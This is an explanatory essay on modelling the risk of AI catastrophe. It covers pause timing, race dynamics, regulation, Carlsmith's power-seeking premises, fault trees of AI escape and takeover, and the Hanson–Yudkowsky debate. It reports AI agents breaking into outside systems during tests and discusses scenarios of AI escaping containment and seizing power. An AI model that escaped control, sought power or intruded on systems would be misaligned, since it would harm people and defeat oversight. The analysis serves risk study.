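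In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work removes risk at 5 percent a year before the system exists. The rate rises to 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months afterwards, then falls to 25 percent a year for the following year. A pause of 1.3 years before the system exists would cut the risk by 6 percent of its value, while the same pause afterwards would cut it by 48 percent. The same number of people would die of other causes during either pause. In many of the scenarios, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

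Gan reaches almost the opposite conclusion with the takeoff model that the AI Futures Project's example supplied with numbers. A month's pause saves

m·A − w

of cumulative hazard, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. Gan identifies this as the condition that Binder and Bostrom use. At the start of the takeoff, with the usual amount of safety research, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month saves about 0.12. As the takeoff proceeds, less hazard remains and the current model becomes more dangerous. From month 15.9 of the 18, pausing adds to the risk.

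A later pause can still be better in Gan's model, but only if two assumptions change. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best date for a one-year pause is still the start. If half of early knowledge is also useless by the end, the best date moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start.

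The two models differ mainly in what the undeployed system can do. In Bostrom's basic model, it is harmless until someone launches it, so the only deaths during a late pause are those that would have happened anyway. In Gan's, the laboratory is already running a dangerous model. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, which suggests that studying a powerful system can be dangerous. Bostrom allows for something similar by doubling the death rate once general AI exists. If it exists at the outset and the starting risk is 20 percent, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about 7 months. The case for a late pause therefore depends on how well developers can contain the system while they study it.

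### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most serious objection is that the model counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns of "other important factors, not covered here" that anyone would need to consider before deciding which timeline is best overall. He had planned to include future generations in the analysis, but put this off to later work that he says may never happen. In 2003, he argued that if future generations are counted, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

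Comparing the numbers from Binder's condition with those from Bostrom's shows the size of the effect. Both start with a risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year. If we count only people now alive, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 percent. If we count only the survival of humanity, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best time is after 38 years, at a risk of 1 percent. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 1.8 billion would die in the extra 28 years. Lowering the risk from 19 to 1 percent would save, on average, about 1.5 billion of the 8 billion people alive today. These numbers are close enough that also counting people who might live later would easily make the longer delay better.

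The constant death rate is also a weakness. A rate of 1/40 gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it places too many of the deaths in the early years. About 0.8 percent of people die each year, not 2.5 percent, so the model overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With the lower rate, the formula gives a wait of roughly 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so a more realistic answer lies between the two.

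Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner raise a different problem in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Adding up personal life expectancies treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths, even though people may sensibly accept a higher risk of their own death than of everyone's, because their children and others would survive them.

Another objection is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom tests this by assuming that the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as general AI exists, before anyone fully deploys it. If general AI is available from the outset and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discount the future less. The argument for haste is therefore much weaker if people can expect to live to see a later launch.

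Even on Bostrom's assumptions, people would want different launch dates depending on their age and health. The old and the sick have the least to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while the young have more time to wait. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date, though he notes that this reverses if one thinks seventy years make a complete life and later years add little.

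He also treats the best date as a separate question from whether to campaign for a pause. A pause that comes too early could use up political support before the dangerous period. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress faster and riskier afterwards. These objections concern how governments would carry out a pause, and they apply whatever one thinks about future generations.

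### Models that value consumption and future generations

Economists usually ask how much risk a society should accept in return for becoming richer. Charles Jones, whose growth equation most takeoff models adapt, studied this trade-off in 2024. In his model, which Houlden summarises in *The AI Dilemma*, society can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. Society decides in advance how long to leave the AI on, and growth stops when it switches the AI off.

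One more year with the AI on raises consumption by a fraction g for good, but everyone may die, with probability δ. If people value a year of life at v times a year's consumption, they should switch off the AI when

δ × v = g.

With growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, v has to reach 10. Suppose it is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

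- If a doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, v reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way.
- If extra consumption loses value faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, v reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

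The curvature of the utility function, which describes how wellbeing depends on consumption, changes the acceptable risk about eightfold. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model also becomes much greater if AI lengthens lives. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra possessions do, so this version of Jones's model is closer to Bostrom's own.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, compares a world in which AI takes over and the economy grows very fast with one in which people stay in charge and growth continues at 1.75 percent a year. Which is better depends on whether utility has an upper limit. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, wellbeing is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption in multiples of subsistence. Someone who consumes ten times the subsistence level therefore already has 90 percent of the maximum possible wellbeing, and even unlimited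 wealth could not compensate that person for an immediate extinction risk above 10 percent. With a coefficient of 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and enough growth can outweigh a large risk.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient above 1, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. With such a coefficient, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might do without transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. But those estimates come from people choosing between ordinary levels of income, and the result depends on how much a person would gain from being a thousand times richer, which nobody knows. They also point out that the decision may fall to a few executives and politicians who are unusually willing to take risks.

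In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the case for delay depends on whether stagnation is safe. Earlier models mostly assumed that it was, so any risk from new technology increased the total risk. If dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is risky too. Suppose existing weapons and pathogens carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and a transition with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would remove this hazard forever. The cumulative risk of stagnation would exceed the risk of the transition after about 105 years.

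2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, concludes from it that time itself becomes dangerous once any risk exists, and that the reflex to wait is misguided. That is a reason not to wait forever, but a weak reason not to wait ten years, which in this example would add 1 percentage point of risk. It is weaker still if ten years of safety research could reduce the 10 percent by more than that.

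### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator has a harder task than the planners in these models, because it must choose the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan considers a regulator that promises the combined hazard from three leading companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month. It also promises that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead.

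The regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule unless safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as in Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's example. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from being in use would be about 57 times the ceiling, and reducing it that far takes 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity, a laboratory that put all of its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. The takeoff may last up to 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. Even a laboratory that did only safety research would therefore need at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times the fitted productivity to finish in time.

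A productivity of 0.57 isn't enough in practice, since the laboratory also has to develop the models. Gan proposes putting all compute into safety research for 12 months, while capability stands still, and then following the path the laboratory would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, and it keeps growing, so capability research needs only an eighth of it rather than half. The rest goes into safety. This policy keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether some other policy would work.

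At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, and customers get no AI services from the laboratory for 30 months. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the value of those services, because services are much better and more plentiful in the later years. Over two years, they lose all of it. If the regulator could be sure that productivity is at least as high as the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough to leave the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. Evidence about safety research therefore benefits customers directly, even before it makes any system safer.

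The whole plan assumes that knowledge from early models still applies to later ones, and that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the regulator does. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff, learning first keeps the promises only if research is more productive than the fitted value. Compute would also have to grow 32-fold over 30 months, and it is hard to see who would pay for that while the laboratory had no customers. Government funding could solve this, but the cost would then be much greater than the value of the lost services.

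A regulator could avoid promising a risk ceiling it can't meet by regulating the use of compute instead, for example by requiring a minimum share for safety research. Milestones would then arrive on predictable dates, but the risk would depend on how well the research goes. A ceiling limits the risk but makes the dates depend on the research. A ceiling that requires a 12-month delay at the fitted research productivity would require 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A government that fears a foreign rival may find that it has promised a level of safety that requires a longer delay than it will accept.

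### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that learns as it goes, whereas Gan's commits in advance. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company that controls the technology knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gains.

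Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would have scaled up the technology by now if it had been in charge with only public information. It caps the company at that level and updates the cap as evidence comes in. The company may stay below the cap without penalty.

Suppose scaling up a technology by one unit brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it isn't. At a 70 percent chance that it is safe, the expected result is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the regulator allows no scaling. If a year of tests raises the chance that it is safe to 80 percent, the expected result becomes 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and the regulator allows some. A company that receives the full gain but bears only a third of the loss would have gone ahead at 70 percent, since it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4.

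The main theorem shows that society does at least as well under the adaptive limit as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company privately learns and whatever its preferences within the class the model allows. No other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. This is because the company is more eager to proceed than the regulator, so if it still goes slower than the limit, it has probably seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from that caution too. A second theorem shows that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

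The theorems support a particular form of rule, but they don't determine how fast a company should be allowed to scale up. To decide that, a regulator still needs a probability that the technology is safe and an estimate of the harm if it isn't, both of which are disputed. It must also measure how far a company has scaled up, including inside the laboratory. The result is still useful because it answers a common argument against regulation, that companies know more than governments. In this model, a well-set cap can use what the company knows without requiring it to reveal anything.

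In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds safety tests with uncertain results to the model. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because some systems turn out to be safe enough early, but the average risk rises slightly.

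### Rival laboratories

In the models so far, one decision-maker controls the pace. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of a race between AI teams. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how carefully to work. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Each team therefore has a reason to give up some care for a better chance of winning. More teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Better information about rivals can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much care it must give up to get ahead.

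*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds the takeoff model to a race of this kind. Gan calculates how much cumulative hazard an extra month must remove before a laboratory will accept the delay. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.0025, which just makes up for getting the rewards later. For each of three racing laboratories, the threshold is 0.083, about 33 times as high, because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and fears losing a commercial prize to a rival that arrives first.

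Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk. In the race, it lasts the model's usual 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, because Gan set the strength of the contest to match that speed. We can still use the comparison to see which incentive would matter most if the assumptions are right. Without the contest, the takeoff would last 55 months and carry a 12 percent risk. If we average over the two possible orders of removing the incentives, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent. The 69-month takeoff is not ideal for society either, because the laboratories' payoffs leave out what customers would gain from earlier progress.

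Competition also weakens safety measures that don't limit speed. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories respond by racing harder. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the modelled risk to 4 percent.

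In the model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow the laboratories to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. But the model covers only loss of control at these laboratories. Publication would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI, so this result is a poor argument for open release.

### Rival countries

In the theory of investment under uncertainty, it is usually better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain, because waiting keeps the option open. The United States and China are speeding up instead, even though both acknowledge that the result could be a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan attributes this to pre-emption, because the option to wait loses its value if the other side may move first.

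An agreement could restore that value if each side could trust the other to keep it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has fewer left to absorb as it draws level. The leader could therefore pause alone for about a year without being overtaken, but a longer pause would have to be mutual.

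During a mutual pause, either country might secretly continue. The time the other has to notice and restart shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap in capability stays the same, because both countries keep acquiring chips. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster, which makes monitoring cost more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

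The date moves to month 25.5 if both countries commit themselves to the same verified safety research, and to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible, even at the start. The AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese agreement includes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods.

The figure of 18.9 months is the least reliable of Gan's results, because it rests on invented values for what each country gains from cooperating, cheating and racing. Deterrence in the model is also quite weak, since at the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheating follower in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet on average, but a government might reasonably want a higher chance of detection before it stopped its own programme.

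The shrinking response time is a reason to end a pause only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's systems. In the calibrated example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. If only that milestone counted, the follower would gain nothing from its secret advance.

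## Can the risk be calculated by breaking the argument into steps?

The models of delay depend on hazard rates that nobody has measured. Another way to reach a probability is to split the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each step separately. If a catastrophe requires A, B and C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that all of them happen, provided each later probability is conditional, meaning it is estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25 percent. If they always occur together, the second is certain once the first has happened, so the chance of both is 50 percent.

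### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power would achieve. Carlsmith asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

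| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
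| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six premises, such as a company accidentally releasing a system that never looked attractive to use. The product of the six premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound, even for this one type of catastrophe.

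He also calls the numbers unstable. With low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the premises can produce a rise of that size. For example, changing the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent doubles the product.

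Some of the original probabilities are also more out of date than others. Companies now compete to build capable AI agents, so a reader today might treat the first two premises as settled. Multiplying Carlsmith's original figures for the other four then gives a risk of 9.9 percent, without any added pessimism about alignment.

The speed of progress affects the fourth and fifth premises, though it is not a premise itself. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before a trillion-dollar one, and he doubts that damage on that scale would necessarily grow into a total loss of power, especially in a slow takeoff. Rapid capability gain would leave less time to learn from the warnings and make a lead of a few months more valuable. If it raised the probability of the fourth premise to 80 percent and the fifth to 70 percent, the product would be 11 percent instead of 5 percent.

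### When any of several routes is enough

Carlsmith follows a single path, but most accidents can happen in more than one way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of diagram that nuclear engineers developed to show these different paths. A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forwards each time a safety system works or fails. A 1975 American study of reactor safety was the first to use both on a large scale.

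A fault tree connects events with logic gates. At an AND gate, every event below has to happen, so the probabilities multiply as in Carlsmith's chain. At an OR gate, one event is enough. Three independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27,

or 27 percent.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself. Six conditions near the top must all hold:

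1. superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
2. people build an AI that can start the process;
3. containment fails;
4. people fail to give the AI safe goals;
5. the AI does not make its own goals safe;
6. nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Below these conditions, the tree branches into hard takeoffs, which are too fast for people to intervene, and soft ones. Either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Training an AI towards safe goals while it improves works only in a soft takeoff, so safety in a hard one depends entirely on what the designers built in beforehand.

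Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but the risk in their tree depends heavily on whether "and" or "or" gates join the failures. Containment has two lines of defence, which are limits on takeoff and restrictions on the superintelligence that results. They first join the two failures with "or", then restate the condition with "and". If each defence has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75 percent with "or" but 25 percent with "and". The "and" reading fits their definition of containment better, since either defence would be enough to stop the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

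Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before takeoff, including safe goals and openness to later correction. They don't know whether one would be enough or all four are necessary, so they label this gate in their model "AND/OR?". With an independent 50 percent chance of failure for each measure, the overall chance of failure is 6 percent if one is enough and 94 percent if all four are necessary. Better estimates for the individual measures would not settle how many are needed. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate.

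Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, addresses an objection to the usual story, in which a laboratory builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics rightly object that this story requires many specific details to all be true. Sotala responds by listing alternative routes to catastrophe. An AI might become dangerous through an intelligence explosion, through a single crucial ability such as cyberwarfare, or by gaining power gradually as people hand over decisions. It could escape, its owners could release it for profit, or they could follow its advice so faithfully that it is in charge anyway. Only one of Sotala's four example scenarios includes an intelligence explosion, so ruling out a fast takeoff would not rule out the other three.

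Even this list contains an AND gate, because an AI needs both a dangerous ability and the freedom to use it. If each of these had three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance, each would have a 27 percent chance, and the chance of both would be only 7 percent. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a chain can't be more probable than its least probable step, and a set of alternative routes can't be less probable than its most probable route.

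### A map of the whole debate

The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to diagram how the main disagreements about AI catastrophe depend on one another. The diagram builds on an earlier one by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and the software version can take probability estimates.

The diagram begins with background questions, such as how quickly hardware will improve and what human evolution suggests about machine intelligence. These lead to the arrival of human-level AI, then to takeoff, then to the success or failure of alignment. The diagram ends with two groups of catastrophes. In the first, a misaligned AI or a malicious group gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the second, people lose control to many AI systems, none of which dominates.

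Takeoff is therefore in the middle of the model. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives this part three main inputs: general arguments about intelligence, the type and date of the first human-level AI, and the amount of spare hardware. It has four outputs: whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether capability jumps, how fast the economy grows, and whether the most capable AI ends up in a few hands or many. The model breaks down the question of an intelligence explosion further. An explosion can come through better hardware, or through software unless rising difficulty, a low ceiling or slow physical processes prevent it.

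Speed then affects the outcomes in more than one place. Faster progress leaves less time to correct a misaligned system, and it also makes it more likely that one project gets far ahead. A takeover by a misaligned AI requires both, so the two steps are not independent. Suppose fast takeoff has a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that misalignment and dominance by one project each have an 80 percent chance in a fast takeoff and a 20 percent chance in a slow one. Each then has a 50 percent chance overall, and someone who multiplied those figures would get 25 percent. If the two are independent once the speed is known, the correct answer is

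0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34,

or 34 percent. Treating the steps as unrelated misses about a quarter of the risk.

An arrow in the diagram means that one quantity is evidence about another, not necessarily that the first causes the second. For example, an arrow runs from the arrival date of human-level AI to the number of breakthroughs still needed. An early date would suggest that few remain, though developing the AI sooner would not reduce the number needed.

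### Fast takeoff as a branch

The simplest way to include speed is an event tree with two branches. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 70 percent chance of a slow takeoff with a 10 percent risk. The total is

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19,

or 19 percent. Fast takeoff is the less likely branch but accounts for almost two-thirds of the risk. Someone who accepts both risks but gives fast takeoff a 5 percent chance gets 11.5 percent, and someone who gives it 60 percent gets 28.

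This calculation does not show that slowing down a fast takeoff would cut its risk from 40 to 10 percent. Fast takeoffs might be dangerous partly because they follow from a discovery that makes AI both powerful and hard to understand, and slowing down would not undo the discovery. Jackson and colleagues point to computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for predicting the effects of interventions. To use them, a modeller needs to know which arrows are causal.

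*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) includes speed in the steps of its argument: a superintelligent system exists, it already has the knowledge it needs or acquires it quickly, it quickly turns that knowledge into control, the knowledge and control are enough for a catastrophe, and misuse occurs quickly. "Quickly" means between minutes and a couple of weeks. Luuk considers quick learning the weakest step when it requires physical experiments, because choosing a better experiment doesn't make it run faster. In a simulation where physical tests were 100 times as slow as digital ones, even an agent that always chose the best available experiment needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

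The size of that gap comes mostly from the test times Luuk put in, but the point about physical experiments is reasonable. Luuk accepts that it is much weaker for entirely digital attacks. The chain also covers only extremely fast catastrophes, so a low probability for it would be little evidence about an 18-month takeoff, which leaves time for many experiments.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

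Small differences in the probability given to each step become large differences in the product. Six steps at 0.9 give 53 percent, while six at 0.7 give 12 percent. Both 0.9 and 0.7 could be called "likely", so two people can describe every step the same way and still reach very different results.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such calculations usually come out too low. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver got this figure by listing six stages and giving Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

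Yudkowsky argues that three mistakes can make a probability calculated this way too low. First, people don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. For example, a candidate who survives four stages of a contest is probably stronger than anyone thought, which should raise their chances in the fifth. Second, people forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 1, so every extra step lowers the product. If six steps each have a true probability of 95 percent and a cautious forecaster gives each 80 percent, the combined probability comes out at 26 percent instead of 74 percent.

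The first mistake is easy to make with AI because anyone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world where alignment has proved difficult, companies have released dangerous systems anyway, and the damage has already passed a trillion dollars. Institutions in that world have probably responded worse to warnings than we would now expect.

Carlsmith was aware of all three problems. To test whether the number of premises mattered, he condensed the argument from six premises to three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He did not think this removed much of the possible bias, since he was by then used to thinking in six premises. But he points out that a shorter argument can hide necessary conditions, and that someone who estimates the conclusion directly may forget them.

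One commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters used this method all the time. Another objected that the label "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without saying which of its numbers is wrong. That objection seems right, because the multiplication is valid and a critic should be able to name a step that deserves a higher probability or a route that is missing. One surprising nomination is also weak evidence of a general bias, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

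### Do lists of routes overstate it?

The same reluctance to use extreme numbers has the opposite effect on a list of alternatives, making the total too high. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 10 percent. A forecaster who feels that 1 percent is overconfident and gives each route 5 percent will get about 40 percent.

A list of routes to harm can also count the same danger more than once. If three routes each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the total risk is about 27 percent if they are independent, 30 percent if no two can happen together, and 10 percent if they always occur together. An AI-run cyberattack and an AI-run biological attack may both require a capable system that has harmful aims and has escaped control. If such a system is unlikely, listing more attacks that require one adds little to the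 total.

Defenders of such lists can reply that the total is inflated only if people overestimate the probability of individual routes or ignore what the routes have in common. A list can also be useful without a total. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala used one to argue that blocking a single route would not be enough to keep AI under control. That conclusion holds whatever the probabilities are, as long as the remaining routes are real. But it doesn't establish how large the risk is, and people who call the case for AI risk "disjunctive" sometimes speak as if it did.

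*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach with that of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who argued in 2022 that any of several conditions could cause catastrophe. On that view, humanity survives only if it avoids all of them. If six things must go right for humanity to survive, each with a conditional probability of 0.7, the chance of survival is 12 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 88 percent. If six things must instead go wrong for catastrophe to occur, with the same probabilities, the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent.

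The objection to long chains of steps therefore applies to pessimists too, because a long list of things that must go right can make survival look less likely than it is. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety or disaster needs more special conditions, which arithmetic can't settle.

### Timing, feedback and missing branches

A basic fault tree accounts for whether events happen, but not for their order. Suppose a dangerous capability has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and a safeguard against it independently has the same chance. A tree that multiplies the chance that the capability arrives by the chance that the safeguard doesn't gives 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. But there is a 64 percent chance that both arrive, and if each is equally likely to come first, the capability comes first in half of those cases, which adds 32 percentage points. The chance of a period without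 protection is therefore 48 percent. Rapid capability gain causes much of its harm by making capabilities arrive before safeguards, so a tree that ignores timing can miss most of its effect.

Feedback is also difficult to include, because fault trees and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram have no loops. An early accident might lead to rules that prevent a later one, or it might weaken the institutions that would have prevented the later one, as in the gradual catastrophe that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes. A modeller can approximate a loop by drawing a separate copy of each event for every year. The number of probabilities then grows quickly, because a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

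A Bayesian network is a diagram that attaches such conditional probabilities to its arrows. Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks for dangers with many dependent steps, partly because modellers can update the estimates as new tests and incidents come in. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to provide well-calibrated numbers.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because a factor that matters a great deal on one route to harm may hardly matter on another. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, so a low autonomy score should not reduce the estimated risk of misuse. They instead examine the barriers on each route separately.

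Finally, a tree can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that the method suits reactors because engineers can identify most of the ways a reactor can fail in advance. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Barrett and Baum put boxes labelled "other" at several points in their tree. This is more honest than leaving them out, but anyone who wants a total probability has to choose probabilities for those boxes without knowing what is in them.

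## How do people judge the risk without a model they trust?

Most people with a view on rapid capability gain formed it by comparing AI with something that had happened before, listening to experts, reading a detailed scenario or looking at how today's systems behave, rather than by using an equation or a fault tree. These methods draw on evidence that the formal models leave out, but they have their own weaknesses.

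### Comparing AI with the past

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange as a book. Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

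Hanson compared AI with earlier changes in the rate of growth. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the next change resembled these, it would take a few years at most, and output would then double every week to month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. No small group ended up with everything in the last two changes, which Hanson attributed mainly to ideas leaking to competitors.

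Hanson also drew a closer comparison, to the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community.

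Yudkowsky thought the relevant precedents were the first self-copying molecule and the human brain. Each introduced a new way of searching for good designs, and whatever had it first outpaced everything else. An AI that redesigns itself would also search in a new way, so he saw no reason to expect its effects to resemble those of farming.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. The rule estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the record is 50 teams of toolmakers, none of which took over the world, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2 percent. If the record is Yudkowsky's two precedents, both of which did take over, the rule gives 3 in 4. The gap between the estimates comes entirely from the choice of record. Neither man made this calculation, and nobody should believe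 either number.

Yudkowsky objected that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the question in advance. Hanson replied that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics on many cases, whereas few people besides Yudkowsky had adopted the concepts he devised. Both objections seem fair. Comparing AI with the past still requires a theory of which features matter, because we need one to pick a reference class.

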